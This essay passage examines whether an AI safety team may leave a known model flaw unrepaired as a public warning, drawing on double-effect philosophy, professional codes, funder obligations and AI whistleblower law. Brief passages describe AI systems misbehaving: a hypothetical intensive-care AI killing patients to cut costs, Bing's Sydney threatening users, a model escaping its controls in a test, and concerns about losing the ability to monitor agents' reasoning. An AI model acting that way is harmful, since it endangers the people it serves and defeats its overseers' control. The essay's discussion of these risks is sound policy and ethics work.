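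The team might say that it intends no harm, since it needs the flaw to stay open but doesn't need anyone to suffer from it. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even a terror bomber could make a similar claim, since she only needs her victims to seem dead until the war ends. Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They say that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought this was absurd, but admitted that it is difficult to say how close a harm must be to a person's plan before the person counts as intending it.

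Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the difficulty. His test is whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves her purpose, and they suffer harm through it. It doesn't matter whether she wants the harm itself. He thought such choices carry an offensive presumption that the victims are available for her purposes.

One of his examples closely resembles leaving a flaw unrepaired. Doctors face a new and deadly disease without the resources to treat everyone. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, and the stubborn cases go without. In the other, they deliberately leave the stubborn cases untreated to study the disease, and expect to do just as much good in the long run. The same patients go untreated in both, but the second plan seems harder to justify because the doctors benefit from those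 patients' illness.

Whether the safety team is like the second group depends on how its warning works. If a private copy of the model would worry the lawmakers just as much, exposing the public adds nothing, and the team has no excuse for prolonging that exposure. But the lawmakers may be worried because millions of people are currently using the flawed version. In that case, the users' exposure helps persuade the lawmakers, and the team is keeping the users exposed partly for that reason. Quinn thought such acts could be justified, but only by a larger benefit than would justify the same harm as a side effect.

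Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, note that Quinn restricts his account to cases where the agent violates somebody's rights. Without that restriction, it would count against a commander who sends soldiers into battle in a justified war. Even with it, they think, the account applies to people the principle was not meant for. For example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but Sam is sitting there. Jack gets him to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. The account applies to Jack because he used Sam and violated his right not to be deceived, and Sam died as a result.

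Jack's case does little to excuse the team, because he couldn't have foreseen the drunk driver, whereas the team knows how criminals use the gap. The team can instead ask whether users have a right to the repair. Users probably do if the team is made up of the company's own engineers.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, found a different fault in this line of thought. She considers the idea that using people is wrong because of the attitude of seeing them as tools. She imagines a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs, but who refrains only because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. The surgeon sees the sixth patient as a tool and still does the right thing. Similarly, an engineer who closes the gap only to impress her manager has still treated the users rightly. If the repair is impossible this year,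 an engineer who is secretly pleased to have such a good example may be a worse person for it, but she has not made the users any less safe.

Reibetanz also considers a version based on the treatment itself, under which it is wrong to involve people in one's purposes without giving them a chance to consent. She objects that this would also forbid benefiting people as a means without asking them. Her objection doesn't help the team's case, because its users bear a risk now and may never benefit.

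In principle the team could ask for consent by telling users about the gap and letting them decide whether to keep using the model. But the notice would also inform criminals, and the team couldn't get consent from the many fraud victims who will never have used the model. Medicine has more experience with consent, and even there people disagree about whether it is enough. During the West African Ebola epidemic, some commentators objected to trials that gave a comparison group only supportive care because the disease was so likely to kill them, even though those patients had doctors who were trying to help them.

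### A small harm now against a large one later

People who defend leaving a problem unfixed can accept all of these objections and reply that far more is at stake. If a small disaster would frighten governments into preventing a large one, a person who prevents the small one may be responsible for more deaths.

Part of this is plausible. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments often react to events and find it politically difficult to act on predictions, so advocates have an easier case to make after an actual failure.

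Kulveit gives the best version of the argument, using the example of a proposed dam. The dam would hold back the floods that come every year, every five years or every ten, but it is too small for the fifty-year flood and might even burst and make that flood worse. Because the dam would make the valley feel safe, people would build houses close to the water, and more of them would lose their homes in the fifty-year flood than without the dam. Kulveit thinks that some AI safeguards could work like this, by stopping the moderate incidents that would otherwise have made people act.

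This version avoids Quinn's objection. Somebody who refuses to build the dam because he thinks it would drown people isn't using the flooded families as a lesson.

A commenter replied that there are already houses beside the river. Kulveit had said he was not advocating that anyone create incidents. The commenter accepted this, but thought Kulveit was still advocating that people fail to avert them. It seemed "naïvely evil" to him to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. He granted that preventing one might sometimes be wrong too, if it made extinction more likely. But he distrusted plans that depend on predicting other people's mistakes, partly because they make it easy to fool oneself.

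A third option is to build the dam and put up a sign saying how large a flood it can hold. Likewise, the safety team can close the gap and publish what the repair doesn't cover. People do ignore signs, so this would not remove all false confidence. But much of the danger in Kulveit's story comes from the villagers not knowing the dam's limits, and its builders are well placed to tell them.

The defence is also weak because it assumes people will recognise that AI caused the small disaster. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that manages intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimise cost and suffering. The first hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one family suspects murder because their relative held an important position. By the time investigators find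 the cause, most of the public has lost interest, and some commentators are asking whether the patients should have been on life support. Elmore calls it callous to hope for disasters. She also thinks they teach people nothing unless somebody has already explained the danger, which advocates can do without a disaster.

The writer Gwern, whom a reader quotes under Elmore's essay, makes a similar point about failures that hurt nobody. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users. Some people were frightened. Microsoft treated the threats as a bug and kept adjusting the system, and before long other people were setting Sydney's outbursts to music. Gwern compares this to the way industrial accidents develop. A fault causes no damage at first, so the staff get used to it, and eventually the plant blows up. The team's lawmakers may likewise get used to an unrepaired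 flaw if they hear about it for a year and nothing terrible happens.

Ryan Greenblatt doubted Kulveit's argument for a different reason. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of danger were to avoid looking for it, since a company that catches its system misbehaving also gets evidence, without anyone having to get hurt. He asked for an example of an incident that better safeguards would prevent, and that would provoke a strong response while posing little risk of extinction itself, because he found such cases hard to imagine. Kulveit replied that it matters a great deal who has the evidence. If a company stops an incident privately, he expects it to announce vaguely that its safety systems worked, and he doubts that it would shut anything down.

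OpenAI's reported decision to shelve its next model in September 2026 partly supports each of their views. The company was responding to its own tests, as Greenblatt would hope, but it might have been less careful without the public embarrassment of the Hugging Face break-in.

Some defenders will say that the numbers settle the matter anyway. Suppose the open flaw will cost 200 lives this year, and that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. On expected deaths alone, leaving the flaw open is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

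200 / 8,000,000,000,

or one in 40 million. Almost any story about a worried senator will meet that standard. The trouble is that much worse acts would meet it too. If killing 200 people directly would alarm the senator just as much, the calculation recommends that as well, and most people will take this as a sign that it leaves something out.

The calculation is also very unstable. If someone discovers why the flaw was left open, the public may stop believing safety researchers. If the plan then raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 40 million on balance, it causes 400 expected deaths instead of breaking even. No one can estimate the effect of a scandal or a Senate hearing that finely, or even be sure whether the net effect is positive. The team can predict the 200 deaths much more reliably. The defence needs a benefit large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty, and a reason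 to think that no demonstration on a private copy would achieve it.

### Four different acts

Critics sometimes attack an act that advocates are not defending. An engineer who plants a flaw, or tells criminals about an existing one, so that the damage will frighten people causes harm. The engineer would nearly always be deceiving people too, because the plan works only if they believe the damage was an accident or someone else's crime. Kulveit expressly denied advocating such acts.

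The team that turns down the weekend repair is withholding a repair it owes, because it controls the system and nobody outside the company can fix it for the users. This is nearly as hard to justify as causing the harm, and for users who lose their savings there may be no difference. A short delay could be defensible if the team first protected people another way, such as by switching off the affected feature. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. For the team, that might mean the tedious work of maintaining a flawed copy for the hearing while everyone else gets the repaired version. If it skips this work, it leaves its users at risk to spare itself some inconvenience.

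Choosing another project is much more ordinary than leaving a repairable problem in place as a warning. A university researcher who thinks human feedback hides faults, and studies something else, resembles the doctors who treated the easiest cases first. She owes the users of a company's model no particular repair, and nobody will take the model's failures as evidence that she tried and failed. She may reasonably stay out of a whole field because she guesses that it will save a few lives soon but lead to more deaths later, since both parts of that guess are so uncertain. She has less of an excuse if she knows of a specific fix that would protect people next month and could hand it over in an afternoon. She is free to argue in public that others should leave the field too, but she would need a much better case for trying to stop them, because she would be keeping help from people whom somebody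 else was willing to protect.

Finally, an advocate can make a sacrifice herself to give a warning, as the hunger strikers did and as an employee does when she gives up her shares. Writers on double effect discuss a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. They usually excuse him by saying that he intends to shield the others and only foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say that this person intended the harm. That makes it hard to claim that the soldier doesn't intend it when he jumps. A simpler explanation for judging the two people differently is that the soldier is risking his own life.

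The safety team could apply this to its demonstration by fixing the flaw for users and keeping one unfixed copy that contains the team members' own bank details. It could then invite the lawmakers to watch someone steal those details.

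## What professional codes and funders require

The safety team owes its users a repair largely because of its job, and many professions write such duties into a code. A code usually sets out what members may say in public, whom they serve and when they must report a danger. No code appears to bind AI safety advocates as such. Nobody licenses them, and no professional body can bar them from campaigning if they exaggerate.

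The nearest thing to a professional code for AI safety advocates comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. AAAI adapted its code from that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and addressed it to practitioners, students and "influencers". The code forbids "deliberately false or misleading claims" and expects AI professionals to disclose a system's limitations and problems to the appropriate parties. Its wording covers many advocates, but AAAI can do little to enforce it against people who never joined. In a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, the political philosopher Rob Reich argued that professional ethics in AI were still "immature".

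### What AI safety organisations publish about themselves

The codes that campaigns and AI safety groups publish tend to cover how members treat each other. Stop Killer Robots' *Code of Conduct* (2021), from a campaign against autonomous weapons, promises members freedom from intimidation and discrimination. Cape Institute for Safe AI's *Code of Conduct* sets expectations for people who join the South African group's courses and events. PauseAI has detailed community rules on harassment, alcohol and reporting misconduct, but none on what members may claim about AI.

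PauseAI does make a promise about honesty in its statement of values. It says that it does not "sugarcoat" its message, and that it is free to say what it believes because it has no stake in an AI company. In the same statement, it asks members to be extra careful not to look crazy. An organiser who expects extinction within five years may find it hard to say so without looking crazy. PauseAI also welcomes people whose main worry is cybersecurity or democracy, as long as they want a pause, so a lawmaker should not assume that every member he meets is there for the same reason.

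People who join a PauseAI protest make a separate pledge to be nonviolent, to promote "actionable solutions" and to avoid statements that may undermine the movement's message or reputation. A protester who notices an exaggeration on a banner would have to choose between this pledge and the honesty that the organisation claims for itself. PauseAI could remove the conflict by adding that correcting an error never counts as undermining the message.

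Other groups have published strategies. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most capable AI. Under ControlAI's 2025 *Direct Institutional Plan*, supporters tell lawmakers about the danger of superintelligence and propose laws against it. Anyone can check whether these groups are doing what they announced, but a strategy doesn't list the methods of persuasion a group would refuse to use.

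### Codes from neighbouring professions

Many advocates do work that resembles the work of an older profession, so five American professional codes are useful for comparison. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a code for engineers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has one for computing professionals that applies to its members in many countries. The American Bar Association has the Model Rules of Professional Conduct for lawyers. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) has a code for people who run publicity campaigns, and the National Institute for Lobbying & Ethics has one for lobbyists.

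| Code | Statements | Choice of work | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers (NSPE) | Be "objective and truthful", and don't omit material facts | Act for an employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees" | Hold public safety "paramount"; if overruled when life or property is at risk, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority |
| Computing (ACM) | Make no deliberately false or misleading claims | Make the public good the "central concern" | Report signs of risk; it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" |
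| Lawyers (ABA) | Don't knowingly make a false statement of material fact | Follow the client's decisions about "objectives" | May break a confidence to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" |
| Public relations (PRSA) | Be "honest and accurate in all communications" | Act as "responsible advocates" for those represented | No specific rule |
| Lobbyists | Be truthful with officials, and correct significant errors | Advance the client's or employer's interests | No specific rule |

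Some of these codes are easier to enforce than others. State courts have adopted versions of the lawyers' rules, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose her licence. NSPE and ACM can discipline only their own members, and most software engineers at AI companies have no engineering licence. The PRSA gave up most enforcement of its code in 2000. So for most people in AI safety, these codes are useful mainly as a record of what similar professions have thought reasonable to demand.

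### The unrepaired flaw under these codes

A member would violate all five codes by telling lawmakers "we have no idea how to fix this" while knowing how to fix it. Some codes also clearly cover paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The engineers' code forbids statements that omit a material fact, and the official comments on the lawyers' rules treat a partly true but misleading statement as a misrepresentation. Either standard would bar the team from using the flaw's age to suggest that nobody could fix it.

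The lawyers' rules also deal specifically with legislatures. A lawyer who presents a client's case at an official hearing must disclose that she is there for a client, and most of the rules on candour in court apply to her. An engineer who testifies beside her may have no professional code to obey. (Lying to a congressional committee can be a crime for either of them.)

The American public relations code requires members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. Its examples of misconduct include a campaign aimed at legislators on behalf of undisclosed interests. The code didn't apply to ControlAI's anonymous 2023 campaign in London, but the rule supports Neyman's complaint about that campaign.

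By neglecting the repair, the team would clearly violate only the engineers' and computing codes. The ACM tells professionals to plan for "monitoring, patching, and vulnerability reporting" after they release a system, and to undo or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally. A publicist who helps stage the demonstration breaks no such rule in her own code, since she couldn't have repaired the model. A lobbyist has done her job if her client wanted the demonstration and she told the truth about it. A lawyer would be at fault only if her client wanted the flaw fixed and she pursued a new law instead. Neither the neglected repair nor the false statement would violate PauseAI's codes for protesters and for its community, although the statement would plainly contradict the honesty PauseAI professes.

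The team might reply that it does hold public safety paramount, because a law that prevents a catastrophe would protect far more people than fixing one system. Neither NSPE nor the ACM says how to weigh today's users against everyone who will be alive later. But their more specific rules concern the systems that professionals build and the dangers they know about. An engineer who leaves her own system unsafe to help pass a law would struggle to show that either organisation meant to allow this.

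In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier realised that a strong enough wind could bring down the Citicorp tower in New York, which he had helped to design. He told the owners, and for weeks welders strengthened the joints at night. Hardly anyone in the neighbourhood knew how serious the danger was until *The New Yorker* published the story in 1995. LeMessurier did the repair that the safety team is putting off, and many engineers admire him for it. But Citicorp had played down the danger in public, and people who lived and worked nearby never got to decide whether to stay away during a storm. Under the engineers' code, making the building safe would not excuse misleading the public.

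None of the five codes requires a professional's work to express her alarm. The lawyers' rules reject a similar idea by stating that representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities. Outsiders can learn this convention, and because of it few people assume that a murderer's lawyer approves of murder. AI researchers have no such convention, so someone like Carlsmith has to explain himself.

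The codes can also restrain alarm. NSPE lets engineers publicly express technical opinions that rest on knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject. An expert in safeguards can say with authority how often a current model fails, but needs to be more careful when predicting when a future one might kill everyone. In its rule on reporting danger, AAAI warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and asks professionals to assess the situation carefully first. This advice is sensible, but a manager who doesn't want to hear about risks could easily use it to discourage reports.

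### Schneider's double ethical bind

A rule about accuracy is easier to follow in a report than in an interview where the journalist has room for only two sentences. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described this difficulty in *Discover* magazine in 1989, and people have misquoted him since.

He said that scientists are bound by the scientific method to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But they are also human beings who want a better world, which for him meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. To achieve that, they need broad public support, which requires a lot of media coverage. So they "have to offer up scary scenarios", make simplified and dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. Each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest,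 he said, and he hoped this meant being both.

The *Detroit News* printed a shorter version of Schneider's remarks in an editorial attacking him. As reproduced by ClimateSight, a blog about climate science, this version left out the promise to tell the whole truth, the reference to climate change, the remark that no formula would help and the hope of being both effective and honest. The remaining words were all Schneider's, but they made him sound as though he were recommending that scientists trade honesty for publicity. The blogger, Kate, found thousands of copies of this version online and emailed him about it. He replied that it was "a major misquote" that left out the last sentence and the context.

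Some of her readers thought the full passage was hardly better. They argued that a scientist who leaves out doubts to win support misleads people, however good the cause. Kate answered that Schneider was criticising the way the media forces scientists into this position. She is probably right about what he meant, since he ended by hoping for both. But he did say that scientists "have to" make little mention of their doubts, and a listener who hears only the frightening scenario can be misled about how certain it is.

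Schneider later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as loaded dice, and wanted scientists to back up their short statements with articles and books that include the caveats. Metaphors are the better remedy, because someone who saw only the interview won't see the caveats in a book. Often the caveat is also short enough to include in the statement itself. For example, an advocate who describes a frightening recording could say how many attempts it took to get it.

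In 2014 another climate scientist, Simon Donner, suggested that scientists treat science and advocacy as opposite ends of a continuum rather than as two separate activities. He wanted each scientist to choose a position on it deliberately, using research on communication and critical self-examination. An AI researcher near the scientific end might report how often a model's safeguards fail. Closer to advocacy, she might say that they fail too often, and closer still, she might call for a particular law.

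Her values play a larger part with each step, and she should make that clear. But she can demand a law as truthfully as she reports a failure rate, though Schneider's contrast between "honest" and "effective" can suggest otherwise. Audiences also seem to accept a fair amount of advocacy from scientists, judging by the experiment in which a climate scientist lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power.

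Schneider's advice was about how to phrase a warning. A scientist who followed it could still spend the whole year on research, so the bind is no reason for the safety team to give up the repair.

### What an advocate owes to whoever pays

The team also has to consider who is paying for its year of work. Suppose a foundation gave it a grant to lower the risk from AI. By the team's own estimate, the demonstration would lower that risk about 30% less than the repair would. The team prefers the demonstration anyway, because it thinks the public deserves to see the flaw.

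It should share its estimate with the foundation, explain why it still wants to do the demonstration, and ask whether the foundation agrees. If it reports that it chose the most effective project available, it is lying to its funder. It can also mislead the foundation with true statements, for example by filling the report with newspaper headlines so that the foundation assumes the repair would have achieved less. An organization can deceive its funder in either way without ever misleading a lawmaker.

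The account should come before the work starts, while the foundation can still move its money. Under the lobbyists' code, which is a good model for this, lobbyists should keep clients informed and, where possible, let them choose between strategies. Engineers must similarly tell their employers when they believe a project will fail. Neither rule stops a professional from arguing for the plan she prefers.

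How much freedom she has depends on what the funder paid for. With a general grant to reduce risk, she can switch projects whenever she honestly thinks another would do more good, though she should probably tell the funder about a large change. If the grant was for repairing safeguards, she needs permission to switch to the demonstration, even if it would be better, because the funder chose repairs. Likewise, people who gave money for a public campaign could fairly complain if the campaigners decided that engineering was more useful and spent the money on that.

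United States tax law also allows charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts to do only a limited amount of lobbying, and it bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying. A demonstration that informs the public about a flaw is usually acceptable. Using it to urge lawmakers to vote for a particular bill may count as lobbying, and a foundation that paid specifically for that could owe tax on the money.

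The foundation can accept a smaller reduction in risk for its own money, but it can't agree on behalf of the model's users to leave them exposed. The moral objections to keeping the flaw open therefore remain even if the funder fully supports the plan.

Funders can also affect what advocates are willing to say. The lawyers' rules address this problem by letting someone other than the client pay a lawyer only if the client consents and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's independent judgement. No such rule protects an AI policy researcher from a foundation that quietly declines to renew her grant because it finds her warnings too alarming, or not alarming enough. She can at least tell her audience who pays her. NSPE requires this of engineers when interested parties pay for their technical arguments, and by that standard an advocate should mention it if a funder owns shares in an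 AI company.

If the team works for the company that made the model, the payer is its employer. Engineers who were asked to fix the safeguards are not acting as faithful agents if they quietly spend a paid year on a demonstration that embarrasses the company. They can openly argue for the demonstration, refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, or resign and campaign at their own expense. But if managers order them to leave a dangerous flaw open, their professional code requires them to object, and to notify an appropriate authority if life or property is in danger.

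### Reporting danger from inside a company

AI companies have their own rules for staff who want to raise a concern. OpenAI published a policy for this in 2024 and has an anonymous hotline for employees. In its scaling policy that year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said that agreements with departing employees would not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

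Such rules help only if managers listen and employees trust them. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Within days the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

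Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

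OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter, but it did not say what else they had done. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees hypocrisy in a company that promises outside evaluators access and then fires people for allegedly sharing information with them. Koch and his co-writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral, and outsiders can't judge the dispute without the evidence OpenAI is keeping private. Whichever side is right, someone whose job includes talking to evaluators would be wise to get written instructions about what they may share.

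American law gives AI whistleblowers less protection than many might expect. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they cover only reports of illegal conduct. Much of what the signatories feared was legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes much the same situation two years later. No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

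California's SB 53, a law specifically for AI companies in force since January 2026, protects staff who report a breach of the law itself, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The safety team's flaw would probably not qualify, even if criminals used it to rob thousands of people, because each robbery would be a separate incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible. The law as passed covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may include the safety team, but a salesperson who found the same evidence would have to rely on other laws.

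SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect an employee who tells a journalist about the flaw, and it doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting a danger or violation covered by the bill. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September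 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Even this bill might not protect an employee who reports only that she expects a later model to kill everyone. Courts already apply the "substantial and specific" test to federal employees, and they consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Extinction is clearly serious enough, but a general forecast gives little evidence that it is likely or near. The employee would have a stronger case if she reported something specific, such as a test in which a model escaped its controls and the company's decision to release it anyway, and she could still add what she fears will follow.

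Proving retaliation is difficult under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a risky product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she denies. They point out that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will notice.

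Other protections depend on where an employee works. Tam notes in *United States* that Connecticut has passed a law on internal reporting of AI risks and whistleblower protection. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law has since the 1990s protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026.

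Federal law may change in 2027. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, but would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress, but that nobody yet knows what AI legislation they will pass. Supporters of Grassley's bill will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

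Some advocates don't want employees to wait for that. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin urges staff to object loudly when their company does something bad, and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He argues this works because companies are afraid of losing people they need. That fear protects a researcher whom several competitors want to hire much more than it protects a junior employee or a contractor. Any of them should ask a lawyer what they may disclose, and to whom, before following his advice.
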